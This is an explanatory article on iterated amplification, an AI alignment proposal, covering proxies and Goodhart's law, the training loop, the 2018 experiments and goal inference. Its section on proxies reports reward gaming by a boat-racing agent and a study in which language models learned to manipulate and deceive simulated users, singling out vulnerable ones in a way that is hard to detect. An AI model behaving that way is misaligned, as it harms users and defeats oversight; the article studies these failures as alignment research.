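# Iterated amplification: learning goals from an assisted human's behaviour instead of an explicit reward

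## Tasks for which nobody can supply a training signal

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither do well nor reliably judge. The system learns by imitating a person who uses several copies of it as assistants, rather than by maximising a score that someone has written down. The hope is that it learns the person's goals from how they split a problem into parts and combine the answers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, working at OpenAI, set out the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) and tried it on small algorithmic puzzles.

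A machine-learning program improves by adjusting itself in response to a training signal, which indicates how well it is doing. Researchers usually take this signal as given and ask how best to learn from it, but OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), points out that somebody has to produce it. The program can't learn the task without a signal, and it may learn something nobody wanted if the signal is wrong.

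### Labels, rewards and demonstrations

A spam filter is trained by supervised learning. People label thousands of emails as spam or not spam, and these labels are the right answers that serve as the training signal. The program predicts each email's label, and the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring its next predictions closer to the labels.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require examples of correct behaviour. For example, a heating controller might try different settings through a winter and receive a score at the end of each day, which is lower the bigger the gas bill and the more hours the house was cold. Nobody tells it what the boiler should have done at six in the morning, but training shifts it towards whatever tends to score well. The rule that turns a day's behaviour into a score is called the reward function. People can write that rule by hand, as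 here, or they can collect human judgments of good and bad behaviour, train a second model to predict those judgments, and use its predictions as the score.

A program can also learn by imitation. A steering program, for example, can learn from recordings of a careful driver by predicting what the driver did with the wheel at each moment. This is close to supervised learning, with the driver's action as the label. The important point for iterated amplification is that imitation uses no score, so the training never rewards the program for finding a style of driving that the driver never showed. A large part of the dispute over the method is whether this makes imitation a safer way to pass on a goal.

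### Where the signal comes from

Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by who or what can produce the training signal, and give a supervised learning example and a reinforcement learning example for each category.

| | An algorithm can supply the signal | A human can supply the signal | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
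| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

A training signal is easy to supply for board games. A few lines of code can determine who has won a game of Go, so a program can get a correct result for every game it plays, however many it plays. OpenAI also gives the example of checking whether a list of numbers is in order.

No such code exists for driving "well", which is in quotation marks in the table because it has no exact definition. But a person can demonstrate good driving, or watch the machine drive and judge the result. According to the 2018 paper, most machine learning at the time used either human labels or hand-written rewards, and researchers were only beginning to explore reinforcement learning from human judgments. That description is now out of date: by 2024, developers of language models were already looking beyond paid annotators'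 feedback to thumbs-up ratings from ordinary users.

Neither source provides an adequate training signal for designing a transit system. Suppose a city has to choose between two designs. An experienced planner can say which one looks better, and a program could learn to imitate the planner, but the planner's judgment may be very far from the best possible. The city could instead train a program to predict how transit systems fare in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. Even complete records would not settle the choice, because someone still has to decide how to compare benefits to different groups of riders, which risks are acceptable, and how much disruption now is worth a saving later. Christiano and colleagues treat these value judgments as part of the task, and they want the program to learn them along with the engineering.

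The other examples are setting economic policy, advancing the frontier of science, and managing the security of a large computer network. These are hard in different ways. A person can tell whether one line in a log file is suspicious, but nobody can read all the lines a large network produces. The transit system is hard partly because of its size, but also because of delay and contested values. A method that builds large judgments out of small human ones is an obvious answer to the problem of size. How well it handles contested values must depend a good deal on the person who combines the judgments.

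In 2018 the three researchers knew of no general method for tasks beyond human scale, and they gave two reasons for wanting one. The first was usefulness, since supervised and reinforcement learning are both powerful wherever a training signal exists. The second was safety, which depends on what people do when they lack an accurate signal but train a system anyway.

### What happens to a proxy under pressure

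For such tasks, people use a proxy, which is something they can measure soon and easily and that tends to go along with what they want. The paper's example is user satisfaction. Long-term benefit to society is very complicated and nobody can measure it in the short term, but users will readily say how satisfied they are, and the two may well be correlated.

This difficulty is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who put forward the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. The law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

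Suppose a service's satisfaction score is *s = b + e*, where *b* is the long-run benefit to its users and *e* is everything else that affects ratings, such as a cheerful manner, flattery, or a fault the users haven't noticed. Across today's services, *e* may be small and roughly constant. Then *s* tracks *b* and is a good measure of it, but only among services that nobody built to maximise *s*. Training a system to maximise *s* raises *b* or *e*, whichever is easier to raise, and once improvements in *b* become too difficult, the remaining gains come from *e*. If some ways of raising *e* also reduce *b*, the score keeps rising while users end up worse off.

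Christiano and colleagues expect that a system trained hard on user satisfaction might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. They add that such failures, at large scale, could cause whole systems to crash.

Amodei had already reported a small, harmless version with Jack Clark in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. Clark and Amodei trained the agent on the points, assuming they would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

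Rewarding steps along the way, as in the boat race, is a standard technique. DeepMind (2020) explained that some objectives are much easier to learn if the learner gets some reward on the way to the goal instead of a single reward at the end. But the extra rewards can change which strategy is best, and in the boat's case they made circling a better strategy than racing.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (NeurIPS 2022) proves a theorem that bears on whether a more careful designer could find a proxy that is safe to maximise. The paper calls two reward functions unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the score on one while lowering it on the other. If the learner can choose among all stochastic policies (rules that assign a probability to each action in each situation), two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning that it gives every behaviour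 the same score and so expresses no preference. But if the learner can choose only from a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist. The theorem also leaves open whether training would find a bad policy, since it proves only that one exists. Proxies can work well enough when they are optimised only mildly, so the worry is about strong learners.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) comes close to a direct test of training on user satisfaction. Williams and Carroll used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with the others, which makes the behaviour harder to detect. Because the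 users were simulated, the experiment doesn't measure how many real people a model could manipulate this way. It does show that models trained on feedback will learn to exploit weak spots in its source, even rare ones.

One of the fixes OpenAI suggested in 2016 for the boat-racing agent was to drop the reward and let the agent imitate human players. Nearly all of them would try to complete the course, so a program that copied them would do the same. This works because any player can show what finishing a race looks like. But nobody can demonstrate how to design a transit system much better than people do now. Imitation avoids the proxy reward, but it seems to limit the learner to the demonstrator's level, which is by definition too low for tasks beyond human scale.

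Christiano and colleagues think a learner can acquire a goal that no one can write down or judge directly if it imitates a person who can consult several copies of the current learner, rather than a person working alone. As the copies improve, so do the person's demonstrations. The researchers describe the objective as "implicit" in how the person coordinates the copies.

### How the proposal came about

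Paul Christiano, the paper's main author, began publishing the ideas behind iterated amplification online in 2014, before he wrote the paper or joined OpenAI. He finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then went to OpenAI to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. By the time Filan (2021) interviewed him, he had moved to the Alignment Research Center.

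In December of that year Christiano described approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate rather than pursuing an outcome. Christiano saw at once that the weaker of the two, agent or overseer, would limit how good the agent's decisions could be. He suggested starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthening both together. In an essay on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, he grouped approval-directed agents with imitation learners because both are guided by what a user would want done now rather than by a distant goal.

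In a January 2016 post, Christiano described an ideal to aim at, which he named HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers questions with the help of a machine, which answers exactly as that person would if they could also consult the machine, and so on without end. He thought this was the best precise definition available of a person's considered judgment, but acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

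In October 2016 he took up the problem of turning a weak system into a stronger one, which he called capability amplification. Since nobody can say what a good policy for a powerful AI would be, he proposed defining a procedure that turns any policy into a better one. His example was a machine that cannot answer, on its own, whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person can answer the question with the machine's help by asking it how solubility is measured, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), and how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The person then concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

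The 2018 paper turned this line of thought into a trainable method. OpenAI announced it on 22 October, saying that the idea was in its very early stages, that the experiments covered five toy problems, and that no actual human had yet played the human's part. A week later, Christiano (2018) began republishing the older posts in order, together with the paper and newer essays by himself and others, as *Iterated Amplification*. He wrote there that the informal intuitions behind the scheme may matter more than the scheme itself.

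Opinion on iterated amplification falls into roughly three camps. Christiano and colleagues hold that leaving the goal implicit in an assisted person's behaviour reduces the reliance on crude proxies, so long as people can break hard tasks into easier ones. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (November 2018) argues for an explicit reward function, learned from users' feedback, which an agent is then trained to maximise. Sceptics doubt that the parts of the scheme can work together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, went through Christiano's earlier writings and could find no concrete setup in which they all do.

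## How iterated amplification trains a learner

The 2018 experiments trained a program to answer questions. Christiano and colleagues call the human expert *H* and the learner, a neural network, *X*. When *H* receives a question, *H* can ask several copies of *X* subquestions before answering. The human and the copies together form the amplified system, written Amplify^H(X). *X* then learns to predict the amplified system's answers, just as it could have learned to predict the answers of *H* working alone.

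Answering with the copies' help is the amplification step. In the distillation step, *X* learns to give the same answers in one run of the network, without subquestions. In *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) compare the human's contribution to the two parts of a recursive algorithm, which solves a problem by calling itself on smaller problems. People supply answers to the easiest questions (the base case) and show how to get from a harder question to slightly easier ones (the recursive step), and the program has to build up everything else.

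Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would involve learning a reward function from the amplified system and then training *X* to maximise it. In their experiments, though, *X* learned to copy the amplified system's answers. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls this version imitative amplification and defines it as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that same model.

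### Four processes at once

A network may need millions of examples, more than a person could provide. So the researchers train a second network, *H'*, to stand in for *H* by predicting its next subquestion or final answer at each point. They expected *H'* to need much less data than *X* because it only has to learn how *H* splits questions and combines answers, not how to solve whole tasks. Four processes then run in parallel.

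1. The program draws a question Q, and *H* answers it with *X*'s help. *H* asks a subquestion Q1 and gets *X*'s answer A1, then asks Q2, and so on up to Qk, where k is a number that the researchers fix in advance. *H* then gives a final answer A. The program stores the exchange as a transcript, (Q, Q1, A1, ..., Qk, Ak, A).
2. *H'* trains on the transcripts. It learns to predict the entries that came from *H*, which are the subquestions and the final answer.
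3. The program draws many more questions and answers them with *H'* in *H*'s place, again with *X*'s help. This combination is Amplify^H'(X). The program keeps only the question and the final answer, (Q, A).
4. *X* trains on these pairs by supervised learning, with A as the label for Q.

The pairs don't include the subquestions the amplified system used to reach its answers, so *X* has to learn its own way of getting from Q to A.

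OpenAI describes the training as a sequence in which people first demonstrate small subtasks and then split slightly larger tasks into pieces the system can already handle. But the program mixes easy and hard questions in one pool, and the sequence emerges without anyone scheduling it. *X* starts by answering at random, so *H* gets nonsense back from every subquestion and can answer only the questions that need no help. *X* learns to copy those answers. *H*'s subquestions then start to get sensible replies, so *H* can answer slightly harder questions, and *X* learns to copy those answers too. The program discards each question-answer pair after about ten uses, so the bad answers from early rounds don't stay in the training data for long.

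One round of training isn't enough for *H'*, because *H*'s next step depends on *X*'s last reply, and *X*'s replies change throughout training. One of the experimental tasks, shortest path, is to find the distance between two points on a network of one-way links. *H* asks *X* for the first point along the route and checks whether a link leads there. If none does, *H* gives up and returns a question mark. Early in training, *X*'s suggestions will usually fail this check, so an *H'* trained only on early transcripts would be good at giving up but would have seen few examples of what *H* does when a suggestion passes, which is to ask for the remaining distance and add one. *H* therefore has to keep answering some questions, and *H'* has to keep training on the new transcripts, for as long as *X* is changing.

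*X*'s training target also changes as *X* learns, because *X* is copying a system that includes *X* itself. To make training more stable, the researchers ran the amplified system on a running average of *X* over about 1,000 training batches instead of on the newest version. Early trials suggested that this helped, and it didn't slow learning much.

The loop resembles the training of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero's network suggests moves, a slower search runs the network many times to find better ones, and the network then learns to predict what the search found. But the rules of the game determine whether AlphaZero has won, while iterated amplification relies only on *H*'s way of splitting questions and combining the replies.

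### Thirteen steps round a cycle

The simplest of the five experimental tasks is permutation powering. A permutation is a rule, σ, that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two items going to the same place. Take the numbers 1 to 8 and let σ send them round a single cycle:

1 → 3 → 5 → 7 → 2 → 4 → 6 → 8 → 1

Thus σ(1) = 3 and σ(8) = 1. Here σ^n(x) means the place reached after n steps from x, and the question is what σ^13(1) equals.

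*H* doesn't see the whole cycle. But *H* may ask what σ(x) is for any single x, and the program looks up the right answer without involving *X*. Christiano and colleagues call this a primitive question. *H* also knows a rule for splitting long walks into shorter ones. To take an even number of steps, take half of them and then the other half. For an odd number, do the same and add one step at the end. In symbols:

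σ^(2n)(x) = σ^n(σ^n(x))

σ^(2n+1)(x) = σ(σ^n(σ^n(x)))

Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, *H* first asks *X* for σ^6(1), and *X* answers 6. *H* then asks *X* for σ^6(6), and *X* answers 2. Finally, *H* looks up σ(2) and answers 4. The transcript contains the original question, the three subquestions with their replies (6, 2 and 4), and the final answer. Only the pair "σ^13(1)?" and "4" goes into *X*'s training data.

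*H* needs the first reply to ask the next subquestion. If *X* had wrongly given 5 as the first reply, *H* would have asked for σ^6(5), received 1, looked up σ(1) and answered 3. Following the rule would not have revealed the mistake to *H*.

The method works on the 13-step question only if *X* can already take six steps, but at the start of training *X* can't take even two. The table shows how *X* learns to take more steps, with a new question at each stage.

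| What *X* can answer alone | What *H* can now answer with *X*'s help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing reliably | 2 or 3 steps, using look-ups only | σ^3(1): look up 3, then 5, then 7. Answer 7 |
| Up to 3 steps | 4 to 7 steps | σ^6(1): *X* gives σ^3(1) = 7 and σ^3(7) = 6. Answer 6 |
| Up to 7 steps | 8 to 15 steps | σ^13(1): *X* gives σ^6(1) = 6 and σ^6(6) = 2, look up σ(2). Answer 4 |
| Up to 15 steps | 16 to 31 steps | σ^27(1): *X* gives σ^13(1) = 4 and σ^13(4) = 5, look up σ(5). Answer 7 |
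| Up to 31 steps | 32 to 63 steps | σ^55(1): *X* gives σ^27(1) = 7 and σ^27(7) = 6, look up σ(6). Answer 8 |

By the fourth row, *X* has learned to answer the 13-step question "σ^13(1)?" with 4, without stopping at 6 and 2. *H* can then use that ability as a single move in a 27-step question. In practice the stages overlap, because *X*'s accuracy on each range of steps rises gradually.

*X* may solve the problem differently from *H*. On this cycle, eight steps lead back to the start, so thirteen steps end in the same place as five. A network could learn that shortcut even though *H*'s rule doesn't use the length of the cycle. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen in general, and they count it as an advantage. People can often divide an interesting problem into parts, but solving the parts separately can be much less efficient than treating the problem as a whole. They use the division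 only to produce training data.

Using *X* saves *H* a lot of work when questions branch. If *H* applied the halving rule all the way down without *X*, the 13-step question would take thirteen look-ups, which is no better than walking round the cycle. Other problems would take much more work. Evans and colleagues give the example of 384 × 19, which a person could split into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and then split each of those again, until only single-digit products and multiplications by ten remain. The number of pieces in such a tree can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Rohin Shah wrote in his Alignment Newsletter that iterated amplification replaces a huge tree of humans with a single human split, and uses the current AI system to answer the subquestions.

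In the ideal case, repeated training would still produce the answers the full tree would have given. This ideal is HCH, the endless hierarchy of people consulting copies of themselves. Hubinger says that reaching it would require a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so any real *X* can at best approximate it.

The approximation can also fail outright. Evans and colleagues point out that a small, simple network can't learn to multiply large integers in one run, even when it trains on correct products. Training it on its own earlier answers would generally make the learning harder. No network can compress every exponentially large tree of calls into a single call. They don't consider this fatal, because AlphaZero's network is very strong by human standards even though it doesn't capture perfect play either. Where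 distillation loses too much, they suggest keeping the slower amplified system for hard questions.

### Practice questions and long documents

The pool has to cover every subquestion that the amplified system will ask, as well as the questions people care about, because *X* gets better only at the kinds of question it practises. If the pool contained only 13-step questions, *X* would never train on six-step ones, so it would keep answering *H*'s subquestions with nonsense and the 13-step answers would never improve.

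For permutation powering, the researchers did this by giving each of the five ranges for the number of steps in the table (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63) an equal share of the questions. Drawing evenly from all the numbers from 2 to 63 would have put just over half of the questions in the top range and about 3 percent in the bottom one, where all the learning has to start. The mix also affects how *X* divides its limited capacity between kinds of question.

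This was easy to get right because the researchers had written *H*'s rule themselves and knew which questions it would produce. For a realistic task, the designer might start with a set of questions that matter, and would then have to add the subquestions they lead to. When *H* is a person, the designer can't work out those subquestions from a formula.

Many questions also depend on far more material than one person can take in. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a hundred-page design document and the question "what are the largest risks when implementing this design?" The answer depends on the whole document, but *H* may be able to split the question without having read the document, and can look at small parts as needed. Ideally, each subquestion depends on a smaller part than the question it came from, until the last ones concern single facts. OpenAI's example is defending a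 collection of servers and routers, which a person could split into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The interaction is harder to handle because it can't be studied by looking at the servers or the routers alone.

The experiments used the same arrangement on a small scale. *X* processes the whole context, such as every link in a network, while *H* and *H'* receive only questions and answers. Processing the context took most of the computation, so *X* does it once and reuses the result for many questions and all their subquestions. This made training about ten times faster.

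### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with well-known solutions, "which we pretend we don't know", as OpenAI put it. A hand-coded algorithm played the part of *H*. It could split a question and combine the replies, but the researchers didn't let it solve the whole task, though they could have written a program that did. The table gives each task's question, a simplified version of *H*'s rule, and the number of times training called on *H*.

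| Task | Question | How *H* splits it | Calls to *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where do n steps from x lead? | Take half the steps, then the other half, plus one if n is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given a list of definitions that refer back to one another? | Look up x's definition; if it uses y and z, evaluate both and combine them | 6,000 |
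| Union find | Several separate trees each contain one labelled point. Which label belongs to the tree containing x? | Find a point on the way from x to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y along one-way links? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all binary strings that match a pattern with gaps? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

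Each task has a size, such as the number of items in the permutation or the number of points in the network. Training began at size 8 and ended at size 64. The program moved to a larger size once *X* could predict at least 85 percent of the amplified system's answers. This figure excludes the question marks that *H* returns when the replies are inconsistent or inconclusive, because they are easy to predict and don't show that *X* has learned the task. The test compares *X* only with the amplified system, so even the decision to increase the size didn't use correct answers.

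The shortest-path task shows how loosely a split can relate to the original question. In permutation powering, *H* always asks about a shorter walk. But when *H* has to find the first point on the route from x to y, it starts by asking *X* that same question. It then gets a second candidate by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x. If only one candidate is really a neighbour of x, *H* returns that one. If both are, *H* asks *X* about distances and returns the one closer to y. As long as *X*'s distances are roughly right, the comparison tends to produce a somewhat better answer than *X*'s first guess. *X* then learns from this answer, so the next comparison starts from a better guess.

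For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on the true answers by ordinary supervised learning. With both methods, they started with small instances and moved up to large ones, because otherwise even supervised learning takes too long on these tasks. They tested each network on new examples, a third of them at size 8, a third at size 64 and the rest in between.

Iterated amplification learned all five tasks, and at worst it needed modestly more training steps than supervised learning. The aim was only to match supervised learning, which had the true answers, while using much less information.

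The method also needed about twice as much computation per question, because the program had to produce the answers before *X* could learn from them. Each answer took between three and ten calls to both *X* and *H'*. *X* trained on each question-answer pair about ten times, so producing a pair took roughly as much computation as learning from it. A second machine generated the pairs in parallel, which kept the total training time the same.

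The most encouraging result is that iterated amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to *H*, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. If a person took one minute over each call, the shortest-path task would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. At the same speed, ten million labels would take one person more than 80 years. *X* still trains on an enormous number of question-answer pairs, but *H'* and the copies of *X* produce them, so the expert only has to provide enough transcripts for *H'* to learn the rule.

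How much this saves depends on how simple the rule is, and in these tasks it fits into a line or two. Christiano and colleagues expect the numbers to be much larger for realistic tasks, where *H'* might have to be a high-quality language model. They still think that learning to split a task will usually be easier than learning to do it, because splitting a task with *X*'s help is easier than solving it without that help.

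Language models of that quality are now common, and researchers train them to split questions. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained "decomposer" that writes a list of subquestions for every problem in a training set. A second model uses the lists as hints on problems it fails to solve unaided. The decomposer closely resembles *H'*, but the second model trains by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on checking its answers. The method therefore depends on the kind of training signal that iterated amplification is designed to do without.

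### Why the learner trails the system it copies

For permutation powering, Christiano and colleagues also tracked the accuracy of *X* and of the amplified system separately for each range of steps. *X* was always less accurate than the amplified system on questions of the same length, which they attribute to *X* learning to imitate that system.

Accuracy falls as the number of steps rises. With two or three steps, the amplified system soon gets everything right, because *H* needs only look-ups, and *X* lags slightly behind. With four to seven steps, the amplified system is slightly less accurate than *X* was with two or three, since it needs two correct replies from *X* for each correct answer. For instance, if *X* answered six-step questions correctly 98 percent of the time and its errors were independent, the amplified system would receive two correct six-step replies for about 96 percent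 of 13-step questions. *X* would then learn from the amplified system's answers and be slightly less accurate still. Later experiments provide better evidence on whether such losses build up over many rounds.

*X* can learn from the amplified system's answers as long as that system is ahead on some range of questions. Once *X* catches up on that range, further progress has to come from longer questions.

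*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) found a similar shortfall in language models trained to copy a Bayesian agent, a program that keeps explicit probabilities and updates them as answers come in. On a circuit-decoding task, the models' success rate rose from 0 to 0.927, while the agent's was 1.00. In film recommendation, their score rose from 50.4 to 90.0, while the agent scored 92.9. In a word-guessing game, the average number of attempts they needed fell from 31.97 to 3.37, while the agent needed 2.29. But the agent wasn't made of copies of the models and didn't improve along with them, so the results concern only distillation, not the full loop.

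*X*'s imitation of the amplified system doesn't fully explain why it trails that system. A learner can outperform its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random. Suppose the amplified system gets a type of question right nine times out of ten and makes a different mistake each time. The best single prediction is then the right answer, and a learner that always gave it would be more accurate than the system it had copied. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, a small follow-up study of what happens when the overseer sometimes fails, *X* became more reliable than the amplified system training it. The author warns that the experiment doesn't yield many insights, since the model was tiny and the tasks were easy, and mistakes had made some of the other results useless. Still, the result suggests that copying can filter out some errors. It wouldn't help with a mistake that *H* makes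 every time, because the wrong answer would then be the best prediction.

### Limits of the experiments

No human took part in any of this. The hand-coded *H* always applied the right rule, without the fatigue or mid-task changes of approach that a person might show. Christiano and colleagues say their results provide no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks, or whether a network could learn the messier splits that people would produce.

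The tasks were also simpler than questions about a transit system. Whenever *H* asked a primitive question, the program immediately gave a correct answer, so the reasoning always started from reliable facts. Evans and colleagues add that the researchers trained a new model for each task, and that each question was split into smaller ones of the same kind. For example, a question about a shortest path led to more questions about shortest paths. To answer a question about a transit system, a single learner would have to handle questions about construction costs, interest rates and how much people mind waiting.

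The researchers chose these tasks partly because the answers were known, which let them run tests with few resources and measure exactly how well *X* had done. But the method is meant for questions that nobody can answer, where there would be no known answers with which to train a comparison model or measure *X*'s accuracy.

As of mid-2019, according to Evans and colleagues, this was still the only paper that had implemented the method, and nobody had published research on applying it to tasks in ordinary language.

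## The case for leaving the goal implicit

In iterated amplification, the human's behaviour alone determines what counts as a good answer, without an answer key or score. For Christiano and colleagues, the standard is implicit in how the human, *H*, coordinates the copies of *X*, including which subquestions *H* asks and how *H* interprets the replies. They want *X* to learn this standard while it learns to do the task.

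The argument has five premises.

1. On tasks beyond human scale, nobody can write down what makes an answer good, or reliably judge a finished answer.
2. A person can still split such a task and combine the results, and in doing so applies a standard.
3. A learner that predicts the combined answers well enough has to pick up that standard.
4. A person with several copies of the learner does better than one copy alone, however good the learner becomes.
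5. The judgment this person would reach with unlimited help is worth aiming at.

If all five hold, repeated rounds should produce a learner that handles tasks no person could do or judge, by the standard of the person it copies. By this argument, imitation also avoids the problem described by Goodhart's law, because further training only brings the learner closer to that person.

### Where the value judgments enter

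Christiano and colleagues work through the comparison of two transit designs. *H* begins by asking which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each, and these questions are then split further. To judge usefulness, the copies of *X* identify groups of riders whom each design serves well or badly, forecast how many people will travel, and estimate delays and waiting times. To judge cost, they look for comparable projects and work out how the proposed one differs.

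Much of this is factual, but the answers don't add up to a verdict without value judgments, which enter at several levels.

| Part of the comparison | What the copies can find out | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Routes, capacity, delays and waiting times for each group of riders | How to set one group's gain against another's loss |
| Risks | Possible problems with each design | Which risks the city should accept |
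| Disruption | How construction affects traffic and the use of land | How much disruption a better service is worth |
| Costs now and later | Interest rates, and returns on other uses of the money | How much the city cares about later years for their own sake |

In the last row, the researchers' outline includes the subquestion "Evaluate our intrinsic time preferences." This is purely a question of value, and *H* can hand it to a copy of *X* like any other subquestion. *X* therefore has to make some of the value judgments, rather than leaving them all to *H*'s final decision, and it learns how from the answers *H* gave, with help, to similar questions. Value judgments also affect which questions *H* asks. For example, a planner who never asks which riders a design serves badly in effect gives those riders no weight.

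Suppose one design saves 20,000 commuters four minutes a day, and the other gives a bus service to 1,000 people who have no car and no service now. Two planners could get the same answers to every factual subquestion and still choose different designs. Copies of *X* trained under each planner would then give the same passenger numbers but choose different designs. To predict a planner's choices across thousands of such cases, a network needs to represent in some form how much that planner values giving people their first bus service, so *X* learns the goal in this sense by learning the task.

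*X* gets this information only from final answers, while *H'* trains on the full transcripts, which include the weighing. Christiano and colleagues expect *X* to eventually help with the weighing too.

The premise about learning is weaker than it may sound, though. A lobbyist might predict a planner's decisions perfectly while wanting something different. Similarly, *X* must represent the planner's standard to predict accurately, but it might not act on that standard in situations unlike its training. The difference between representing the standard and acting on it matters only if *X* sometimes does something other than give its best prediction of the planner's answer.

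The researchers add that if there were an external measure of quality, nobody would need a human to split the question, because an AI could search for whatever way of predicting worked best. Without such a measure, the splitting and recombining define the task.

### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) improved a game-playing program by having it copy a stronger version of itself. They called this method expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. As in AlphaZero, a fast network (the apprentice) learns from a slower search (the expert) and then guides it. The search runs 10,000 simulations before each move.

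In the Hex experiments, a network trained to copy an unaided search became about as strong as that search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. A search guided by the network beat the unaided search in 97 percent of games, while doubling the number of simulations without the network produced a win rate of only 56 percent. These results are good evidence that a learner can catch up with a slower system and then make it much stronger, which is the pattern iterated amplification relies on.

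But every simulated game of Hex ends in a win or a loss, and the search favours moves that lead to wins. AlphaZero's training also depends on an external objective, as the formula that it minimises shows. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give it as:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The middle term trains the network to imitate the search by pushing p, the network's distribution over possible moves, towards π, the search's distribution. The first term connects the network to the rules of the game by comparing v, the network's forecast of the result, with z, the actual result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win). The last term discourages large values of θ, the network's adjustable numbers.

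Iterated amplification has a counterpart to the middle term but not to the first. If AlphaZero's network overrates a position, the games played from it will tend to end badly, and training will lower the forecast. *X* gets no such correction if it overrates trams, so the mistake persists unless *H* catches it by looking up a fact, comparing two replies or approaching the question from another side.

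Christiano and colleagues say their method differs from expert iteration mainly in having no external objective, and their five algorithmic tasks show that training can succeed without one. The experiments are weaker evidence that the method learns good goals, because the researchers wrote *H*'s rules themselves and knew that the rules led to correct answers. *X* was therefore unlikely to learn a bad standard by copying *H* faithfully, but researchers would not have that assurance if *H* were a human planner.

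### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is another way to supply the missing objective. A machine observes what people do, infers the reward function they seem to be pursuing, and then maximises it. This is attractive because the machine could outperform the people it watched by pursuing their goal without their mistakes, but to do this it needs to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes.

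Suppose a city official must choose between a tram line and a bus line. The tram line costs £300 million to build and £100 million to maintain over its lifetime, while the bus line costs £200 million to build and £250 million to maintain. She chooses the bus line, and two accounts of her goal and her errors explain the choice equally well.

| | She discounts on purpose | She underestimates |
|---|---|---|
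| Her goal | A pound spent later matters half as much as a pound spent now | All pounds matter equally |
| Her error | None | She overlooks half of all later costs |
| The sum behind her choice | Tram 350, bus 325 | Tram 350, bus 325 |
| What a machine should build for her | The bus line | The tram line, since the full costs are 400 and 450 |

Watching her make more choices between designs won't help, because both accounts give the same sum every time. Asking her might help, but her replies are also behaviour, and the program would need a theory of her errors to know when to believe them.

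Christiano makes the general point in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He thinks that even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, nobody knows how to extract a reasonable account of what the person wants. Machine learning normally improves a model by making it more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces that person, mistakes included. Doing better than the person requires a model of their mistakes, and accuracy in predicting behaviour doesn't show whether that model is right.

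Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour alone does not determine their reward function. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Any reward function can fit any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

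They then define a reversed planner, −p, which treats every reward function as if it were its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

An official who wants good transport and pursues it sensibly behaves exactly like one who wants terrible transport and gets everything backwards. The second account is barely more complex than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces each pair of a goal and a way of pursuing it, and the second account adds only two minus signs to the program. Some absurd accounts are among the simplest of all, such as one in which a person wants nothing and just happens to act as observed. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a proof, that the account people would consider reasonable is longer because it must include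 how strong each bias is and when it applies.

They argue that inferring goals requires assumptions about what people want and how rational they are, which no amount of observation can supply. They don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless.

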